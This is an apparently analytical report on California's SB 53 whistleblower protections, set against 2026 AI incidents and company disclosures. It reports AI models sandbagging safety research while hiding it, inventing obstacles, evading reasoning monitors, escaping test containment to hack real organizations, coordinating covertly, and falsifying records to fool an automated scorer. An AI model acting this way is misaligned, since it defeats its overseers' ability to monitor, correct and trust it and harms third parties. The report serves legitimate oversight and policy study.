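An employee could have reported this gap under SB 53 more easily than any other in this section. Breaching the framework violates the law, so the safety researcher and the product engineer in the earlier example would both have been protected if they had reasonable cause to believe OpenAI had breached it. OpenAI itself called the wording ambiguous, and a lawyer for one of the law's co-sponsors read it as the Midas Project did. It would be hard to call an employee unreasonable for agreeing with that lawyer,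 even if a court later sided with OpenAI.

The Midas Project noticed the problem without an employee's help, but an employee could help settle it. For example, a memo from 2025 that already used the "in conjunction with" reading would support OpenAI's account. Emails from January showing that staff planned the safeguards and then dropped them to meet the launch date would badly damage that account.

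The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the case as part of a pattern in which commitments "seem to give way" when they conflict with shipping a model. The group tracks changes to safety policies and violations of them. This is useful for finding failures but gives little evidence of how common they are, because the group is much less likely to hear about a launch that a company quietly delayed to keep a promise.

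### Anthropic's August risk report

The second case concerns how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. It is unusually good evidence of what can change between the public and private versions of a risk report, because an outside organization read both. It isn't a case of misalignment, since research could accelerate even if the models do exactly what their developer intended.

Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) on August 14, covering both released and unreleased models through July 15. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

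METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, read the private version. It calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two." The 1.5 percent difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to matter given how uncertain such estimates are. So the public sentence was close to the company's central estimate, but it left out the uncertainty.

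That doubt mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

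METR (2026) had already made a similar criticism in May, when it found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

METR published its own estimate alongside the November review. Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, and other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Because this estimate describes October, it can't show that the August report was wrong about July. The sentence that Anthropic wrote privately but didn't publish is better evidence of understatement.

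An Anthropic employee who noticed the missing sentence in August would have had a weak claim to protection under SB 53. If METR was right that the risk was low, there was no specific and substantial danger to report. The employee could have argued that the public wording was misleading, but Anthropic could point to a central estimate below two as evidence of good faith. The gap became public because Anthropic gave outsiders access. METR worked with the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, so employees could, in effect, tell an outsider what they knew with their employer's permission.

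### What Anthropic redacted

That access came with conditions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators state that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that might help competitors speed up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR saw but couldn't describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

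METR had negotiated the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on it. Readers therefore know there is more evidence than the published benchmarks, which they might otherwise have taken for the whole case. But they can't check that evidence, and METR acknowledged that they have to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster.

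Anthropic also withdrew one part of METR's planned review midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. That part would have checked how the company divided its computing power between improving its models' capabilities and making them safe. When a company redacts a report, the reviewer has at least seen the evidence, but here METR never did. Some people at Anthropic presumably know how the computing power was divided. They might have a violation to report if the company had published a figure for safety computing that they knew to be false, but probably not if it had published none.

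The redactions in METR's November assessment don't show that Anthropic hid evidence of misalignment. Reviews of Anthropic's reports on misalignment are more relevant to the researcher's problem. METR received unredacted versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, a released model, so someone outside the company read passages the public could not. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judges the company's redactions by four criteria, and a later METR review covers five redacted passages.

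The check on the misalignment section of the August report was weaker. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their METR review "relatively lightweight" and say they based it solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but made no redactions. Reviewers in that position can notice when a company softens its private report for the public, but not when it leaves a finding out of both.

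METR's broader exercise in February and March 2026 covered misalignment risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR says that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. This is some evidence that companies don't routinely use redactions to hide the most serious problems, though it covers only what the companies showed METR.

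The writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepted the November redactions as necessary to get any assessment at all. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Congress could use a subpoena to obtain the redacted evidence without an employee risking their job, because investigators can already learn from METR's report that the evidence exists and roughly what it concerns.

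### When OpenAI published the bad news itself

Developers sometimes publish misalignment findings. OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* on November 4, 2026, about two months after releasing GPT-6 Astra. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles when they asked it to help with safety research, and it didn't tell them that it was doing worse work.

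OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, describing the work sometimes as safety research and sometimes as capabilities research. Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items under the safety description and about 16 percent under the capabilities description. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. Astra's drop was associated with its ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI argued that for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, openly refusing would arguably have been right, so the main problem was the concealment. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behavior. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but the company couldn't identify the exact cause.

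This is probably the closest public parallel to the researcher's finding. Employees noticed a released model misleading its developer, which monitoring had missed. SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to publish any of this. It is less clear whether OpenAI had to file a confidential incident report. The model deceived its developer in ordinary work as well as in tests, but the company could dispute that poor research work subverted its controls or materially raised catastrophic risk.

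If OpenAI had decided against publishing, a covered employee who took the finding to the attorney general might well have had no protection. Poor work on safety research could contribute to a disaster if it failed to produce a safeguard that the company later needed, but that chain of events may be too long to count as a specific danger.

When it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had also reported in its safety overview that models of this class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, mainly in tests that instructed them to do so. The company still considered Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. According to Transformer, the independent evaluator Apollo Research concluded that its tests of Astra were of limited use because the model was aware of being tested. Even if a company looks for misalignment in such a model in good faith and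 publishes everything it finds, its report may omit the most important behavior.

### How Anthropic's account of its incidents changed

Anthropic's disclosures were messier and include examples of both late discovery and softened language. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes how this led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. The company began the search on July 23 and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

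In all three cases, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The earliest incidents dated from April. Nobody at the company noticed them for three months, until a search found them within a day. The two affected organizations that Anthropic was able to reach at first had not noticed them either.

In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic realized that its search had missed some runs, including one with a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar or worse severity. It published these findings in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. By then it had publicly released versions of most of the models involved,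 though one was an internal research model.

The September account also corrected the July one. Anthropic had first called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure," because the models repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. In September, it judged that the models had discounted evidence that the internet was real and pursued their tasks recklessly, and it regarded both as misalignment. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

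The corrected account was considerably worse for Anthropic. When the company edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 behaved much the same until the evidence was unambiguous. In one recreated exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. Pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. Some of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. But Anthropic also found that the models never tried to hide what they had done and never pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

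Before July 23, apparently no Anthropic employee knew of the incidents, so none could have reported them under SB 53. Staff at Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment was misconfigured, hadn't noticed them either, and section 1107.1 wouldn't have protected them because they were contractors. Between July 30 and September, an employee who thought Anthropic's first account was too mild could have argued that it was misleading. But Anthropic had presented the account as its current understanding, and nobody had died, so the case for protection looked weak whether the employee reported a violation or a danger.

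Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another incident, which a government tester, the UK AI Security Institute, reported on August 4. Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests, in which it had deliberately been given internet access. Both organizations found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive of the models they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they may have been more aware of being evaluated. If only Anthropic had studied the question, the public might not have learned of the disagreement.

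The August risk report also disclosed a different kind of problem late. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months and that Anthropic downgraded its own February safety verdict. Whether an employee could have revealed this sooner depends on when someone first noticed it. If the company's framework promised those filters for contractors, anyone who noticed they were off would have had a violation to report.

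Self-disclosure on this scale counts against the view that developers publish only what the law requires. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was pleasantly surprised by how much the company revealed voluntarily, but added the condition "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it." Publishing nine damaging findings doesn't rule out a tenth. Anthropic's July search also followed a disclosure by OpenAI, which followed a break-in that the victim had detected. Anthropic might not have looked when it did if an outsider hadn't noticed something first.

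### Which omissions an employee can bring out

Employees can do least about problems that nobody has looked for. A researcher can't report deletions that no one has found, for example. But if the company promised a check in its framework and hasn't carried it out, an employee who knows this can report the violation without knowing what the check would have shown. If the company promised no such check, the employee can only urge it to look.

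Employees matter most when a company has made a finding but not published it, because outsiders usually have nothing to compare and no reason to ask. None of the cases above is clearly of this kind, though OpenAI's finding about Astra was while staff knew of it and the public didn't. But deciding not to publish is often lawful, and then the employee can rely only on the danger ground.

When a company redacts a report, investigators already know that something is missing. The attorney general could ask for the unredacted text, and an employee can help by saying which passage to request. When a company publishes late or softens its wording, an employee can help most by supplying dates and earlier drafts, which show what the company knew when it wrote the milder version. Even then, the attorney general may learn about the gap while the public doesn't.

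### The omissions that never came out

Comparing published reports with later revelations identifies only the omissions that someone eventually revealed. It can show that a kind of omission happens, but not how often, and a kind with no known cases may still be common.

The bias is stronger for some kinds of omission than for others. Suppose that in one year developers leave out ten pieces of required paperwork and ten misalignment findings. Outsiders can check paperwork against a published framework, so they might catch eight of those gaps but only one of the unpublished findings. Paperwork gaps would then appear eight times as common in the public record, even though the numbers are equal. The clearest alleged violation of 2026 concerned a published framework, which is about what one would expect even if unpublished findings were common.

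Companies that publish little also look better in this record. Every omission described here comes from OpenAI or Anthropic, but both released long reports that others could check, and Anthropic gave METR the private version of one of its reports. A developer that publishes a short, vague report and allows no outside reviewers would have few known omissions, whatever its employees had found.

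## What AI company insiders have disclosed, and by what route

Employees of AI developers have disclosed some of what the companies leave out of their reports. In the best-documented case, OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July 2026 and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face, OpenAI, outside investigators and several insiders have each described the incident. The insiders added little to the other accounts of what the models did. They mainly revealed what employees had told executives before the incident.

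### A timeline of the OpenAI incident

The test was ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. Each copy of a model worked as an agent, carrying out a long task on its own. OpenAI intended to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August 26 technical report.

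| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| May 8 to 13 | During training, agents that can't get the files they need try to reach the internet and start leaving one another messages in an internal software service. |
| About May 26 | Agents reach the internet without permission. An OpenAI team notices message-board activity and some of the forbidden internet use. |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that they don't need to stop it. |
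| July 5 to 7 | After an outage, OpenAI finds signs that someone has taken administrator control of the service. It rebuilds the service and resumes the tests. |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent has attacked it. |
| July 19 to 20 | Another alert leads OpenAI to connect its own agents with the attack. It tells Hugging Face. |
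| July 21 | OpenAI publicly admits its models' role. |
| Late July | Reuters reports, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's review has found further escapes. |
| August | At Black Hat, a security conference, OpenAI describes earlier incidents in training and an intrusion into its own systems. |
| August 26 | OpenAI and METR publish separate reports. |
| September 29 | The New York Times reports that two employees had warned executives months before the break-in. |

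The OpenAI team noticed the agents' messages about 46 days before the break-in, and the June alert came 14 days before it. The responders in June knew that agents were using the service as a message board, but OpenAI writes that in early July this was still not apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. The company concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had "missed and failed to act on" several warnings.

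The fullest description of the agents' behavior comes from three outsiders, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

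Wijk and colleagues also concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. This corrected a July report in Fortune (2026), which had described the models as looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. They also researched how to falsify the records of their own work, and in about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, the agents succeeded in places, though always on a small scale.

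CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company itself concluded this was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

### The part played by a released model

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's latest publicly available model when the company admitted the break-in. The unreleased research model caused most of the damage, but agents running on Sol also joined the message board. One of these agents ran its own code on a Hugging Face production server, and others copied small amounts of protected data.

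OpenAI stresses that customers get a different configuration from the agents in the test, which ran without the classifiers that normally block risky hacking. The company believes its production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. If so, the incident gives little evidence of what Sol would do for an ordinary customer, but better evidence of what it may do if those guardrails fail or someone bypasses them. A safety report for a released model ought to discuss that possibility.

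According to OpenAI's report, agents running on another internal model also regained administrator access to the service on July 19 and reached further into the company's systems. That model belonged to the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next release, though OpenAI says the two had different post-training, the stage that shapes much of a model's behavior. A customer deciding whether to trust Astra would probably have wanted to know this, and OpenAI published it before the release.

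### Which facts came from insiders

The two most important facts did not come from whistleblowers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack itself, and OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible.

Insiders, or at least people who knew about OpenAI's internal review, first disclosed that there had been other escapes. In a Reuters account carried by Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, unnamed sources said the review had found additional incidents. OpenAI didn't confirm this at the time, and a spokesperson pointed Reuters to a company statement that it was reviewing "broader activity from our models."

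OpenAI's August talk and report then confirmed the sources' general claim, but not necessarily the incidents they had in mind. One source told Reuters that the other incidents were limited and that none of the agents were believed to have left OpenAI's own network. But according to the August report, agents reached the internet and created files on Hugging Face on May 26. Either the source was describing different incidents or the source was wrong, perhaps because the review had only just begun. OpenAI has not published enough to determine which. Early insider leaks can correctly indicate that there are more incidents to find but understate their severity.

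The warnings to executives also came from insiders, whose account OpenAI has not confirmed. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman, The New York Times, 2026) describes emails from two employees who worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. In the passage that Marcus reproduces in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), the two employees say that OpenAI added no security protocols as a result.

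OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the story (杨, 2026). He added that OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development. In that summary, he neither confirms nor denies the exchange with the executives.

The evidence for the emails is fairly good, because the reporters saw them. The claim that nothing changed afterwards is less well supported, since it rests on the word of the two employees. The emails also don't show that the executives knew what the agents were doing in May. The emails were about monitoring in general, and "months before" the break-in could mean that the employees wrote them before the first message-board post. Employees of a large AI company probably send many worried emails about deadlines, and reporters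 are most likely to hear about the ones that turned out to be right.

Even so, it is hard to see how else the public would have learned of this exchange. OpenAI's August report covered the technical lessons, and the company said it was separately reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents. The outside investigators had agreed not to examine OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to fix the problems, and they looked mostly at the week of July 7 to 13. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from their report except a high-level account of its scope and terms. The investigators write that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond the redactions they note.

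Wijk and colleagues also knew that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting investigators in the future. They acknowledge that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) called the limits of the investigation "terrifying." That seems too strong for a project that gave outsiders more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But even with unlimited time, an investigation on those terms would not have found the two emails.

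### Did OpenAI have to report the incident?

Within days of OpenAI's admission, Arnold and Llerena (2026) went through SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the four kinds of incident require a type of harm that had not occurred. They were unsure about every part of the fourth, which covers deception.

They saw arguments both ways on whether the models had used deceptive techniques against their developer. The models had got around restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen information, but they might simply have used every available means to finish the task. In July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The August finding about falsified transcripts answers much of that question. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than a person,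 but both the scorer and the records belonged to OpenAI.

Arnold and Llerena thought the behavior arguably fell outside "an evaluation designed to elicit" it, because ExploitGym was meant to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The events of May are a clearer case. According to OpenAI's report, the first messages and the first attempt to reach the internet occurred in training runs, so at least that behavior didn't arise in an evaluation.

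They considered the last requirement, that the behavior demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk," the hardest to meet. The incident caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. But the statute's test is whether the risk has increased, not how much harm has already happened. Hundreds of agents attacked a company for about three days without anyone telling them to. If they had inferred that the information they were seeking was on a hospital network or a payment system, the losses could have been far larger. With the August evidence, the argument that OpenAI had to file a report looks somewhat stronger than it did in July, though still far from certain.

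An official of the state's Office of Emergency Services disagreed, telling legislators that the episode did not meet the threshold. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, also conclude that the incident probably falls below the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Senator Wiener now thinks settling for the narrower law was a mistake.

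The answer makes little practical difference for the July break-in. A report would have been confidential and could have consisted of a date and a short description, and OpenAI told the public far more the day after it made the connection. The answer matters more for the May events, because nobody outside the company knew about them. If they were a critical safety incident and OpenAI discovered them on May 26, its report was due on June 10, a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

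### If an employee had told the attorney general in June

Suppose a member of the team that noticed the agents' messages had called the attorney general's hotline on June 15. The employee works on model safety, so they are probably a covered employee. Whether SB 53 protects the call then depends on what the employee reported.

It would probably have failed as a report of danger because the harm wasn't severe enough. The employee could show that agents had already coordinated and reached the internet without permission, which makes a repeat fairly likely and fairly imminent. But even if the employee had accurately forecast the break-in, the harm would have been well below the catastrophic threshold.

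That argument is stronger after June 27. By then, responders had traced suspicious activity inside the research network to agents in a hacking test, and staff had let the run continue. An employee who called on June 28 could have said that capable hacking agents were running with safeguards switched off, and that their developer had seen them exceed their limits twice and had not stopped them. A court might accept this as a specific and substantial danger, but the employee would still have to connect it to a billion-dollar loss or dozens of casualties.

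Reporting a violation would have been the better choice. If the law required an incident report about the events of May 26, the deadline had passed by June 15. The employee would need only reasonable cause to believe that a report was required, even if that belief was wrong. The difficulty is that in May the agents had broken rules but had not clearly deceived anyone, and the evidence of falsified transcripts comes from July.

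OpenAI's framework might have given the employee a stronger basis for a report. If OpenAI had promised monitoring or containment in it but had not carried it out, the employee could have reported that violation without any argument about deception. An employee on the right team could have checked whether OpenAI had kept the promise, which outsiders could not do. So SB 53 might well have protected a carefully written report in June, but a lawyer could not have guaranteed that protection.

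The call also probably wouldn't have prevented the break-in. The attorney general can't order a developer to stop a test, and Bonta's office served its subpoena on OpenAI more than two months after the company's public admission. A faster investigation might have reached someone senior before July 11, which could have mattered because the information was already inside the company but hadn't reached the right leaders.

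A report through the anonymous internal process might have reached officers and directors sooner, but SB 53 doesn't guarantee that, because they only have to see such reports once a quarter. One filed on May 27 might have reached them by the end of June, or not until September if they had already had their second-quarter briefing.

### Speaking to a newspaper instead

The two employees in the Times story used two routes, and section 1107.1 recognizes one of them, writing to executives. It is harder to judge whether their messages qualified for protection. Weak monitoring isn't a catastrophic danger in itself, though it could be a violation if OpenAI had promised better monitoring.

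Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 protected the employees when they spoke to reporters. The article describes them as not authorized to speak publicly, and OpenAI could legally discipline them under both laws for doing so, as long as the earlier emails weren't the real reason.

The newspaper withheld the employees' names, but the executives who received the emails presumably know who sent them.

Yet only the unprotected route informed the public. If the two employees had told the attorney general, the office might never have published anything. SB 53 protects employees most where their information is least likely to become public. That is reasonable for a danger the authorities can fix quietly, but it works less well when the people who need the warning are the model's customers, or a company like Hugging Face that doesn't know it is about to become a target.

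### OpenAI's request to widen the law

On August 21, five days before its technical report, OpenAI asked to extend SB 53 to break-ins by models still in training or evaluation. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major lab to call for changes to the law, which it had once opposed.

The proposed wording concerns threats to a third party's confidential information. It would clearly cover the July attack, and plausibly the events of May 26, when agents used other people's exposed credentials on Hugging Face. It fits the June events less well because the agents took over a service on OpenAI's own network, and the company would presumably say that no third party's information was at risk.

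Arnold and Llerena want a much wider duty, under which companies would report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risk, including unexpected behavior and failures of safety measures. To limit the burden, they would let companies report most incidents on a relaxed schedule and let an agency adjust the details. Under their rule, the company would have had to report the May observation even if nobody could agree whether it was deceptive.

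OpenAI's amendment would help whistleblowers indirectly, because they could report violations of its new reporting duty. It doesn't mention the Labor Code chapter, so the definition of a covered employee and the danger test would stay the same. If such a duty had been in force, even an engineer outside the safety team could have told the state in June that OpenAI had failed to report the events of May 26.

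OpenAI made its request ten days before the Legislature's two-year session ended on August 31, which left little time to act on it. As of early December 2026, no amendment is publicly known, and a new session is about to begin.

### Other insiders and what they revealed

The other known cases include a few specific findings about released models and a larger number of general warnings. The next table lists the main ones. Most happened before SB 53 took effect, so the fifth column gives the likely answer if someone made the same disclosure today.

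| What insiders disclosed | About a released model? | Route | New to the public? | Would SB 53 protect it? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI tied departing employees' equity to a promise not to criticize it (2024) | No, about the company | Press, then Senate testimony | Yes | No | Helped prompt whistleblower bills |
| OpenAI deployed GPT-4 in India in breach of its own safety procedures (2024) | Yes | Public statements by former employees | Yes | Not in public; a current employee could report a framework breach to the attorney general | No known penalty |
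| Microsoft's image generator produced violent and sexualized pictures (Shane Jones, 2023 to 2024) | Yes | Microsoft, then senators and the Federal Trade Commission | Yes | No, the harm is too small | Microsoft blocked some prompts |
| Grok lacked adequate safeguards (Devin Kim, 2025) | Yes | Company leaders, then a lawsuit | The warnings were | Only the part about weapons, at most | xAI fired Kim, who sued |
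| OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation (2026) | No | Social media, after dismissal | Yes | No | OpenAI repeated its commitment to outside evaluators |
| Advanced AI poses serious risks that staff can't freely discuss ("Right to Warn" letter, 2024) | No | Open letter | Mostly a general warning | No | Influenced the debate on new laws |
| AI companies are not handling the risks responsibly (resignations of Jacob Coxon and David Robinson, 2026) | No | Public statements on or after leaving | A general warning | No | Public and political attention |

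### Specific findings about released models

Kim's case is closest to the example of the researcher whose company's model deletes its own failures. BAM Law's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, a law firm's summary of the complaint, describes Kim as an early xAI employee who later led research tooling for Grok, the company's chatbot. Kim says he repeatedly warned leaders that Grok lacked adequate safeguards against discrimination, misinformation and weapons-related answers. xAI fired him in September 2025, days before he was due to present his findings to its leaders. He says he lost equity as a result.

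This is one side's account in a lawsuit, but it shows how an employee's warning about a released model can stay inside the company until after the employee has lost the job. Kim sued in June 2026, nine months after his dismissal. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), he now heads an AI safety think tank. Kang (2026) reports in *xAI Safety* that he also testified about Grok's risks at a New York City Council hearing in October.

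SB 53 wasn't in force when xAI dismissed Kim. If the same thing happened now, he would first have to show that his job leading research tools made him responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. His warning about weapons could then qualify for protection if he had reasonable cause to think Grok gave expert-level help and created a specific danger. Discrimination and misinformation don't fit the definition of catastrophic risk. BAM Law describes section 1102.5 as covering threats to public health or safety as well as violations of law. The section's text is narrower, so Kim's warnings about dangers that broke no law may be hard to protect under it.

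In December 2023, Jones, a Microsoft engineer, found that Copilot Designer, an image generator built on an OpenAI model, could produce violent and sexualized images from innocent-looking prompts. He reported this inside Microsoft, and when the company kept the product on the market, he wrote to US senators and, in March 2024, to the Federal Trade Commission. Microsoft blocked some of the prompts after the press covered his letter. Anyone with access to the product could repeat his tests, so his finding was far easier to confirm than one that depends on internal logs.

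Former OpenAI employees alleged, after leaving the company, that GPT-4 was used in India before OpenAI had finished its safety review. An outsider can see that a model is in use in a country but can't see whether the developer finished its review first.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

Until 2024, many insiders may have stayed silent simply to keep their equity. William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI in February of that year, told a Senate committee that departing employees would lose all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticize the company. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that they had signed it, according to the San Francisco Public Press. For someone who had received much of several years' pay in shares, losing the equity could easily cost more than losing the job.

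AIWI traces the change to the events of April to June 2024, which centered on Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and spoke publicly about his concerns. In June, Saunders and twelve others from OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn About Advanced Artificial Intelligence." The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) quotes the letter's main legal argument, that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity" while many of the risks are not yet regulated. LawAI credits the controversy over the exit agreements with helping to persuade lawmakers to write new protections.

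The exit agreements were a specific finding that the public could check against the documents, while the letter was a general warning about advanced AI and a demand for better ways to report concerns. Neither disclosed how a particular model behaved. They arguably helped later whistleblowers more than any finding about a model has, since SB 53 protects reports of danger, which addresses the complaint that the law protected only reports of illegality. But SB 53 would not protect an employee who revealed a similar exit agreement to a newspaper today.

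Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal from OpenAI in the same year shows the risks of the internal route. In *OpenAI #8*, Zvi Mowshowitz recounts Aschenbrenner's claim that the company told him it fired him, rather than giving him a warning, because of a security memo he had written. Mowshowitz writes that this would be retaliation against a whistleblower if the account is true.

### The researchers who worked with METR

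At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack and that Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research. Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave no written reason but said the dismissal was about "the way I communicated with METR." Balesni said the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He denied sharing its intellectual property.

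OpenAI, however, says that all three broke its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," a research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company gave to NPR. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company called it a "breach of trust." METR declined to comment. There isn't enough public evidence to decide who is right.

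The dispute shows a weakness in relying on outside evaluators to learn what employees know. METR is not one of SB 53's permitted recipients, so an employee who answers its questions depends entirely on the employer's permission, and the employer decides afterwards whether the employee went too far. If one of the researchers had told METR something OpenAI had not approved, SB 53 would not have protected the researcher, even if the information concerned a catastrophic danger. The law might have protected the researcher for telling the attorney general the same thing.

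### General warnings

Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. NPR reports that the Hugging Face attack contributed to the resignation and that the warning drew lawmakers' attention. By early October, Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken." OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

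In July, more than a thousand employees of top AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. In late November, NV's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* summarized an Axios report that staff at both companies feared their new internal models were too powerful to use safely.

These warnings are evidence of what well-informed people believe, and their number makes them harder to dismiss as the complaints of a few unhappy employees. But the attorney general can't request logs to verify a belief that a company's culture is broken, and a customer can't use that belief to decide which model to avoid. SB 53 wouldn't protect a current employee for reporting such a belief as a danger, because the belief isn't specific.

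Someone in Robinson's former position could disclose much more than the public statement did. Whoever leads the writing of a company's safety reports probably knows what the drafts contained and what the final versions left out. While still employed, that person could report a misleading omission to the attorney general as a suspected violation, and SB 53 would protect them if their belief was reasonable. A public remark about culture after resigning is safer for the speaker because it requires no documents and reveals no trade secrets, but it does not change the reports.

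## What theory and laboratory experiments say about protecting whistleblowers

The known cases involve only people who decided to speak up. Economists have modeled the decision whether to speak up and run experiments in which they can also see wrongdoing that nobody reported.

### What an employee weighs

In a simple model, the researcher who found the deletions reports them if

*a × H > q × R*

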